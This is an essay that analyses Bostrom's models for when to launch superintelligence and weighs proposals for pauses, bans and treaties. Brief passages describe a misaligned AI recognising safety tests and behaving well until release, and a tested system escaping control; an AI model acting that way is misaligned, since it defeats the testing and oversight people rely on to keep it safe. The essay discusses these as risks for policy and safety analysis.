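Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because humanity has no safe option. People who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of ageing and disease, most of them within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill her, while the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that adds up. She might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she could die while waiting.

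Bostrom limits the analysis to people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the chance that we live in a simulation, and the moral status of digital minds. He had planned to add an impersonal analysis, but wrote in a note above the copy he posted for online discussion that it "might never get done". The paper was still at version 1.0 in August 2026, and the impersonal analysis does not seem to have appeared. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the online copy he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

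### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it. With superintelligence, medicine could rejuvenate people and hold their yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

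If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after choosing to launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if x is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

The general formula uses the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, m₀ and m₁, and the quality of life before and after, q₀ and q₁. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

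x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent.

This result depends mostly on the assumption about rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life were also twice as good. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But he assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that death is the worst possible result of a failed launch. Someone who fears permanent servitude under whoever controls the technology would accept a lower risk.

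### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people will die before the launch. Suppose p₀ is the risk of launching today and safety work lowers it at a steady rate r. Life expectancy if developers launch after t years is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

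For example, suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting almost nine years raises it to 774, and by then the risk is down to 32 percent. After that, deaths during the wait outweigh the gains from further safety work.

The table gives the best wait for several combinations of starting risk and safety progress.

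| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

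(For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's table repeats the 14.3 years from the column beside it, but his formula gives 31.4.)

Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. This follows from the rule of launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). When the risk halves each year, this target is about 3 percent, and developers reach it quickly. When the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the target is 69 percent, because waiting another year lets more people die while reducing the risk only slightly.

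These waits are probably too short, however, because the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the roughly 62 million who die each year now. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people's risk of death is low now and rises as they age.

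With a death rate of 1 percent a year around the time of launch, and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the risk level at which launching is best drops from 19 percent to about 8 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best wait then grows from eight months to between eight and nine years. If the risk today is only 5 percent, launching at once is still best. A more realistic death rate therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, but it can justify a much longer wait.

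### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 percent, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as the coming year. This greatly reduces the gain from a successful launch, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is now worth about 33 years, compared with about 18 for the ordinary 40. He next assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which makes launching more attractive.

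Bostrom's last change gives each extra year less value as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He represents this reluctance with a standard utility function from economics, in which the value of a life with x discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to x^0.74. He bases the exponent on studies of how people value years of life.

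The table shows the effect of each change. The waits are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

| What people value | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait: 20% risk falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk falling 10% a year | Best wait: 80% risk falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
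| Also make later life twice as good | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Also add diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

The 97 percent figure depends on people caring as much about their thousandth year of life as about next year. For people now alive, waiting 76 years is also almost the same as never launching, because few of them would live to see the launch.

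Once life after the launch is attractive enough, making it even better adds little to the case for launching sooner. Almost all that matters then is the chance of reaching that life, and waiting can improve that chance. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people facing a risk above 34 percent should wait, however good that life would be. Discounting can also favor launching sooner if life afterward would be very much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement earlier.

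The allowance for diminishing returns is fairly mild. Without discounting, someone with this utility function would trade a guaranteed 40 more years of life for a coin flip between immediate death and anything over about 102 more years. Many people would refuse that bet, and for them the table's last row still overstates how much risk is worth taking.

### Who gains from an early date

People differ widely from the average. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has about the same yearly risk of death that everyone would have after a successful launch, because Bostrom took that figure from her age group. Quality of life aside, waiting adds almost nothing to her risk of death while she is young, so she gains from delay as long as the launch risk is falling. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year does best to accept a launch risk of up to 32 percent if that risk falls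 by 10 percent a year.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier date for superintelligence, because they have less to lose and many can't wait for better odds. He thinks the best date is probably earlier still under prioritarian ethical theories, which give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

This depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives than the years they have lived so far, which would make the young worse off. In his example, a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at thirty unless they receive a treatment that would keep them alive until fifty, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom suggests that in rich countries, people now around eighty may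 have the shortest total lives, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, so further years add little. On this view, the best launch date would be considerably later, because an earlier launch would put the young at risk for little benefit to the old. He suspects that people find the idea attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value more time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

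His case against the full cup is good, but comparing total lifespans need not favour launching superintelligence soon. He compares how long people would live without superintelligence. If the launch fails, the children it kills will have had the shortest lives, and someone who gives priority to short lives could reasonably worry most about them.

### Reach AGI quickly, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test the real system and use its help. He therefore divides the wait into two phases, the time until such a system exists and a deliberate pause before full deployment. In his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

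Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then and at the same rate during the five-year stage of the pause. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 15 percent. If launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause is 3.6 months, and the risk at launch is about 8 percent.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. Someone who starts with a 20 percent risk would then do best to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10 percent. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk is slightly higher than on the slower path, but the launch comes four years earlier.

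Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because they end where he assumes that safety progress slows. The models show that a short pause is best if safety research speeds up sharply and then stalls, but they give no evidence that it will. They also place all the danger at launch, although a system powerful enough to be worth studying might escape or be stolen during testing. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects his main points to apply to a more gradual process.

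The strategy's two halves, hurrying to AGI and then pausing, may also conflict. A developer can pause alone only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom puts the leading developers' advantage at a few months. If everyone hurries towards AGI, perhaps no developer will have a long enough lead to pause for 1.3 years.

The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. In the scenario where AGI is available today, the risk is 80 percent, and the slower rate of 5 percent applies in the five-year stage, the best pause is 6.3 years. It would shrink to 2.6 years if deaths doubled because weaker AI systems had made the world more dangerous. If new medicines cut the death rate to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, the best pause would lengthen to 18 years, or to 34 years if the discount rate were also halved.

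People don't need to wait for the medicines to arrive before changing their plans. If they were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a fifty-year delay would cause about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now.

Some readers objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely ageing research is to succeed without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, as would better ways of preserving brains, but noted that technical progress on longevity has been slow. The objection still seems fair, because his main results assume that the death rate stays constant until superintelligence arrives, and even a moderate chance of better medicine would favour a longer wait.

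### Testing before launch

Nobody will know the exact risk of a new system. In another model, Bostrom assumes the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely at first. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers test the system, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

For a simpler example, suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5 percent or an 80 percent risk. If it passes a test, the chance that its risk is the lower one rises from 50 to 83 percent. If the two possible risks are instead 10 and 20 percent, a pass raises that chance only to 53 percent. So these tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't confirm that a less dangerous one is safe enough.

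The best plan is therefore to choose the launch date based on test results instead of fixing it in advance. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 percent a year, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, where AGI is available at once, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because some systems pass early.

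All this assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones. A misaligned system that recognized the tests might behave well until its release, in which case passing would be much weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom points out that tests also help only if developers are willing to delay a system that fails.

### How a pause could backfire

Even if a pause would be best in theory, trying to get one could make matters worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause might come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to them. Governments might respond with rules that created paperwork without reducing the real dangers.

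A pause could push AI work into secret projects or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would shift work towards the military, with less public oversight. If countries agreed to stop, some might cheat, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict. Enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. Meanwhile, computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended.

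Bostrom's other worries include a recession, violence by radicalized campaigners, and a backlash in which AI companies marginalize safety researchers. People would also face the dangers of existing AI systems for longer, without more advanced ones to help manage them.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Governments could keep postponing superintelligence, just as someone who has decided to go swimming can keep putting off getting into the cold water. The people in charge might usually be healthy and not very old, with good personal reasons to wait. By the time they aged, others like them would have replaced them.

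These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead, because this pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium carries more of the risks he lists. An international ban with good verification could avoid secret military work, but it could also last forever. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres are idle.

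Bostrom's list is useful to anyone designing a pause, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. He attaches no probabilities, and some of the same things could happen without a pause, such as countries competing over AI and building military systems. He mentions possible side benefits more briefly, such as more money for safety research. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

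### A deal that kills 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A reader used this to construct an objection about a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Most people would find the deal monstrous, but it counts as an improvement by the test in the first model because average life expectancy rises from 40 to 42 years.

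The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is worse than this deal if future generations matter at all. The deal leaves 3 percent of people alive and able to have descendants, whereas the gamble carries a 97 percent chance that nobody survives.

Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He built the other models because the first leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits. He also sees a possible moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress. And a lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives, which some people consider bad even if everyone started with the same chance.

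The first reply is correct, but the later models have the same problem with a smaller number. In a model with diminishing returns and an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 21 percent. A lottery that gave each person that chance of dying would kill more than 1.6 billion people. The distinction between killing and allowing progress also offers developers limited help, because they would be actively launching a system they believe has a one in five chance of killing everyone. His strongest reply is probably the one about inequality, because a catastrophe that kills everyone does not sacrifice some people for the benefit of others.

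### What living people want

Someone can care only about people now alive and still object to the models, because living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy, the world to go on, or their society to be one they understand. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects it to have little effect overall. A grandmother might accept a later date for superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

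That answer doesn't cover concern for people who don't exist yet. If Scheffler is right about the infertile world, the end of humanity harms the living in a way that life expectancy doesn't measure.

Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. In replies to readers, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete guide, but that it could be part of a broader moral outlook. He also argued that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit present citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. That seems true, but there are many positions between these two, and politicians who spend little on the distant future would still be horrified if everyone became infertile.

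A fairly small concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. In the earlier example with a 50 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait was almost nine years, with a risk at launch of 32 percent. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 22 years and launch at a risk of about 16 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so people can halve the danger to humanity by giving up a modest share of their own life expectancy.

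The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's choice of question as well as his answer. He thinks the limits Bostrom states are a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always tell critics that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

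Bostrom has said that working out the consequences of a serious theoretical position is normal in philosophy, and that his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view. That is a good defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the presentation, since he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "on a person-affecting view" and ends with a slogan that sounds like advice.

Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept these bets. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to a thousand. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to override them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. He is 58, and the best date under the models would generally be earlier for someone his age than for a young adult.

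Haggstrom's most serious objection concerns consent, which he says Bostrom never mentions. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

The main weakness of the surgery analogy is that a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, many of them healthy and most of them never asked. A defender of an early launch could answer that nobody has asked dying people to consent to a delay either. But people don't usually think a patient may impose the risks of her treatment on everyone else, even if she will die without it.

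### Effects too distant to predict

Barnett has a separate argument for building AI sooner. He thinks we should usually choose actions that benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, rather than sacrifice their interests for speculative effects millions of years away. If we delay, people will die who might have lived. That harm is fairly easy to predict, while the benefits of delay to the very distant future are much harder to foresee.

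This resembles the objection from cluelessness, and Greaves and MacAskill's point that extinction is permanent applies here too. If everyone dies in 2035, we can confidently predict that there will be no humans in the year 10,000.

Barnett can answer that a failed launch might leave AI successors of unknown value. We could then confidently predict that humans would be gone, but not how much value the future would lose. His argument about unpredictability is therefore much stronger for someone who already accepts that AI successors could be about as valuable as humans. It is weak for someone who values humanity for its own sake, since they can predict exactly what would be lost.

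Even if we ignore the distant future, an early launch isn't necessarily best. The death of everyone now alive would be an enormous near-term effect. Barnett also counts people who will soon exist, and children born during a delay could benefit from a safer transition. The decision still depends on how large the risk is, how quickly safety work can reduce it, and how many people would die during a delay.

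## The case for leaving superintelligence to later generations

In Bostrom's models, waiting a century is almost never the best choice, because nearly everyone included in them would die before it ended. You can defend a wait that long by counting later generations, or by arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Even in Bostrom's simplest model, never launching is the best choice once the risk passes 97 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is about that great, so they can recommend a very long wait without giving any weight to the unborn. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would also have to count later generations to justify such a wait.

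### What the wait is for

Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. He hoped for several years to create AI as quickly as possible, until he recognized that alignment, the task of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, would not happen on its own. He calls "now or never" a false dichotomy because people can take the time to build it properly.

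Their ban has no end date, but they don't expect it to hold forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on their book's website, argues that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or that somebody would get around the ban. The ban would give biotechnology decades to advance, perhaps far enough for genetic engineering to produce significantly smarter humans. Yudkowsky hopes that such people could solve alignment problems that today's researchers can't.

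Raising human intelligence through gene editing would take at least a generation, since a child whose genes were edited in 2035 would be unlikely to start research before the late 2050s. One online commenter would put off the decision about AI until most people are as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, which they guess would take at least a century or two. Von Neumann is an awkward model, since he favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

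The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that nobody should build AI that outperforms human experts across the board, "Not now, perhaps not ever". He would indefinitely cap the computation used for any one neural network at around the level of the largest systems of the time. By his figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

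Aguirre expects humans to lose control even if alignment succeeds. A system that always obeys will carry out harmful orders, and one that refuses them isn't fully under human control. If a single company or country owned a powerful and perfectly obedient system, its rivals would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. So besides better engineering, the world would need an institution that rival powers trusted to hold such a system, and he sees no prospect of one soon.

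He thinks waiting would sacrifice little by comparison. Of nine benefits that people hope to get from superintelligence, he counts three as almost purely good: cures for disease, the reversal of ageing, and new energy sources such as fusion. Others, like nanotechnology and mind uploading, would be hard to manage if they arrived suddenly. Superhuman advice and planning would in practice mean AI systems telling people what to do. He thinks weaker AI could deliver many of these benefits, though more slowly.

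Aguirre argues that humanity may lose everything if it rushes to build superintelligence, while almost everyone will still share the rewards if it waits. That is true of a ten-year wait, but hardly anybody now alive would live to share the rewards after a century, unless weaker AI had reversed ageing by then.

Ord and MacAskill have discussed a wait with a different purpose, called the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill suggested that such a pause might last "a million years", according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*.

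Yudkowsky and Soares would stop waiting once someone knew how to build superintelligence safely. The long reflection could continue after that, because people who can give an AI any goal still have to decide which goal to give it. If they decide too early, lock-in could make a mistake permanent. But the idea allows people to have help while they reflect. A safe superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers during the reflection, so the long reflection is a reason to delay building one only if humanity can make itself safe without one.

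### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a detailed plan for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

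The draft would prohibit anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could still use existing AI systems and develop specialized ones, such as software for self-driving cars. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also search for chips that companies and governments already own.

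The limit allows a tenth of the computation that one at GPT-4's level would, mostly because the two proposals date from different years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations in early 2024 achieved about as much as 1.5 × 10²⁴ in late 2025, so the two proposals would stop AI at a similar level.

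The same trend explains the draft's most controversial part, its restrictions on research. If algorithms kept improving at this pace, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Eventually a home computer would be enough. The draft therefore forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Enforcers would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Enforcement may be manageable because, by the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

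The agreement has no fixed end, and Scher and colleagues say it could last decades. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. They might also require strong protection against misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and progress on dangers such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and a long agreement lets governments stop early if they need less time.

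Under the draft, most people now alive could take part in the decision if researchers met its conditions in fifteen years. The decision would fall to later generations only if the problems are as hard as the draft's supporters fear.

An agreement to delay superintelligence could also break down. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to decide whether to tolerate that risk or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

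The conditions for lifting a halt may be hard to meet while it is in force, because researchers would need to show that their methods work on systems far more capable than any they could legally train. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a highly capable system is available for study. If he is right, an early halt might never produce the evidence needed to end it. Scher and colleagues reply that stopping later is too dangerous. Once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. They also do not trust AI systems to do the alignment research, because early ones may not be able to solve the problem and those that could are more likely to be dangerous.

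That is a strong reason not to rely on stopping at the last moment, but it doesn't show that researchers could learn enough from weak systems, no matter how many decades they had.

### A thousand years for one percentage point

People who agree that AI companies are moving too fast still disagree about how long a successful ban should last. In one online forum exchange, for example, a participant thought the world was in far more danger of rushing to build superintelligence than of never building it. But if every nation had banned AI research and the ban had stifled the field for decades, this person would argue for relaxing it carefully, as with nuclear power today.

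Another participant saw no reason to worry about a delay of decades. A flourishing civilization could last so long that slowing down for a thousand years would be worth it to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. Humanity might do better to spend 200 years improving its wisdom and decision-making than to concentrate on reopening AI research.

If waiting loses only time, the arithmetic easily favours this person, since Bostrom's version justified a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The first participant objected that waiting also adds risk, perhaps one to three percentage points per decade from nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. The same reduction would then justify a delay of only three to ten years, and the participant saw no guarantee that civilization would become saner over a century.

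One reply is that the risk would not stay that high. A world that could maintain a pause for centuries, without economic collapse or global dictatorship, could probably also prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The remaining risks would be a slide into authoritarian rule, conflicts over ideas, dangers nobody has thought of, and natural disasters, which are very unlikely.

This reply is partly right, because success at one kind of cooperation is evidence of skill at others. But it doesn't guarantee success at others. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres and still keep their missiles. The reply also describes how safe the world would be if a pause worked, whereas the people deciding whether to start one can't know that it will last and have to allow for it failing halfway.

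A fourth participant accepted a delay of a few decades but not a thousand years, partly because people could use the same argument to hold up nuclear power, or anything else with some remote danger, by claiming that more time would make it a little safer. The argument is weak because nobody can check whether a thousand years would really provide the extra percentage point. This is not quite the problem of fanaticism, since one percentage point isn't a tiny probability.

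The same participant imagined a treaty that works well until the modern world order collapses, leaving a few surviving states to race for superintelligence. Building it earlier, under functioning governments, would then have been better. A critic called such a collapse unlikely within decades. That may be true, but the proposal was for a thousand years, and very few political orders have lasted that long. Another commenter would wait one or two thousand years because they think societies have improved over millennia even when they got worse for a century.

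### Asking the living to wait

The fourth participant also thought it reasonable for people to want superintelligence in their own lifetimes, since almost everyone cares far more about themselves than about a distant stranger. Someone replied that people should resist selfishness because it is common. Another commenter doubted that voters would accept a thousand-year wait.

Suppose governments can launch superintelligence today with a 50 percent risk of extinction, or in 70 years with a 1 percent risk. A 55-year-old can expect perhaps 30 more years of life if governments wait and, on Bostrom's assumptions, an average of 700 if they launch today. But for someone who counts future generations, launching today gives up almost half of humanity's chance of a future, or somewhat less after allowing for the risk of extinction from other causes during the wait.

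People who owe their existence to a long wait for superintelligence can't complain that it began, but they can still object to continuing it. If a generation is 25 years, a thousand-year wait requires about forty generations in turn to forgo superintelligence. If safety research makes progress, it will become harder to persuade living people to keep waiting, because a launch will offer them more. A launch with a 50 percent risk offers 700 years of life on average, and one with a 10 percent risk offers 1,260.

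A typical citizen might refuse to accept an early death for strangers unless offered something very good in return, and might ask who is entitled to demand it. One answer comes from the objection to Bostrom's surgery analogy that patients may not impose the risks of their treatment on everyone else.

This answer is convincing while the risk is high, but much weaker once the risk has fallen to 1 percent and another century of work might only halve it. People who died during that century would lose a very good chance of a longer life in exchange for a small reduction in risk. The long reflection requires the greatest sacrifice from living people, because they could go on dying after the technology is safe so that later people can choose their goals more wisely.

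Yudkowsky argues that waiting need not harm the sick and dying. Gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can improve without superintelligence. For people who would die while waiting, he recommends preserving the brain after the heart stops, until medicine can revive them and restore their health. He argues that any AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain. He gives the same advice to people who would risk everyone's life for their own immortality, a position he calls villainy.

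If brain preservation works, it removes much of the conflict between the interests of people alive today and those of future generations. A person whose brain is in storage would benefit from a careful launch of superintelligence two centuries from now, just as their descendants would.

Nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, so the value of the offer depends on how likely preservation is to work. Suppose launching today carries a 50 percent risk, and waiting a century reduces it to 10 percent. Someone who waits gets 40 ordinary years, plus an average of 1,260 more if preservation works. Waiting is better than the average of 700 years from launching now only if preservation has at least about a 52 percent chance of working. If the risk today is 90 percent, an 8 percent chance is enough.

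That probability depends on several conditions. The technique must preserve whatever makes someone the person they are, and an organization must look after the brain for a century without going bankrupt. Civilization must survive the wait, and people at the end of it must want to revive strangers. Some people will also doubt that whoever wakes up is them. Yudkowsky's advice is therefore good for people who share his view of the danger, but less good for those who think a launch today would probably go well.

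Who gets preserved also matters. Few people arrange preservation now, and many die suddenly, far from any facility, or after dementia has destroyed much of the brain. A government that asked its citizens to wait for the sake of later generations could make the request fairer by paying for preservation and for research on ageing. Even then, it would be offering only a chance of compensation, which some people would not want.

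### Bans that never end

A ban meant to last a century might become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes how governments could write a permanent ban into law because they feared AI in general, as people now fear human cloning and the genetic engineering of embryos. Governments could also keep extending a temporary pause, which Bostrom fears too. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident began as a short-term measure, but the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

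Aguirre cites cloning and inherited genetic changes as encouraging evidence that humanity can decline a technology it could have pursued. But Yudkowsky and Soares hope for smarter humans during the wait, who could make superintelligence safe, and they expect to get them through genetic engineering. If the prohibitions are as durable as Aguirre suggests, they may prevent those researchers from ever existing.

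Written conditions for lifting a ban, like those in the draft agreement, would help to keep it temporary, but only if the people in charge wanted to meet them. The other reply is that no ban can last forever, because methods improve and somebody eventually cheats. This makes a permanent ban less likely, but it is little comfort. If a ban collapses because someone builds superintelligence in secret, the decision will have been made by the least cautious people alive at the time, who may be no wiser than anyone today.

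*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes a critic who shares Bostrom's fear of enforcement and worries that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Sam Altman has described the alternative to making AI go well as waiting "for the asteroid to hit". Scott Alexander sees at least a 50 percent chance that, without AI, the next hundred years will end with people dead or societies heading towards a collapse like Venezuela's. *Muddling Along* disputes the assumption that a long halt leads to death or dystopia. In an earlier case, the economy kept growing despite 45 years of lost growth in one industry, because other industries kept innovating.

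That is useful evidence about prosperity but not about political power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and public reporting as safeguards, and point out that states already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, with few ways to stop them from ruling forever.

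The comparison between a long halt and an uncontrolled race is sound, but it omits a shorter halt. A tyranny without superintelligence is less likely to be permanent than one with it, because its rulers still age and its soldiers may refuse orders. However, a halt of a few years would also avoid the race, and it would give governments less time to abuse their powers.

The length of the ban also changes what governments have to monitor. Aguirre says that limits on computation need no privacy-destroying surveillance, because AI chips are rare and very few companies can make them. That may hold for some years, but over a century ordinary computers will probably become powerful enough to matter, and a government that wanted to keep the ban would have to control what people learn and publish about AI.

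## The case for a delay of years

Far fewer of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay than during one lasting generations. If 1 percent of them die each year, about 90 percent will still be alive after ten years. Someone who cares only about living through a safe transition therefore gains if the delay raises the chance of one by a little over a tenth of its current value. Leaving aside other dangers during the wait, a transition risk of 20 percent would have to fall below about 11.5 percent for the delay to be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 75 percent, a fall to 72 percent is enough. So people who think the danger is great can support a ten-year delay without giving any weight to the unborn.

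### A treaty to 2040

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about how governments should handle superintelligence, and the project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

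Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would, which includes cheating. The treaty therefore has to work even if each side is trying hard to break it.

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the US and Chinese governments could control the supply of new ones. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 percent. All these chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could monitor what the other was running. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. China would have a reason to sign an agreement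 because it is behind, and an enforced tie would improve its position.

Under the treaty, companies keep training stronger systems, within a capability limit that both countries raise together. Development stops in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Bostrom also recommends pausing once a capable system exists, though usually for a much shorter time.

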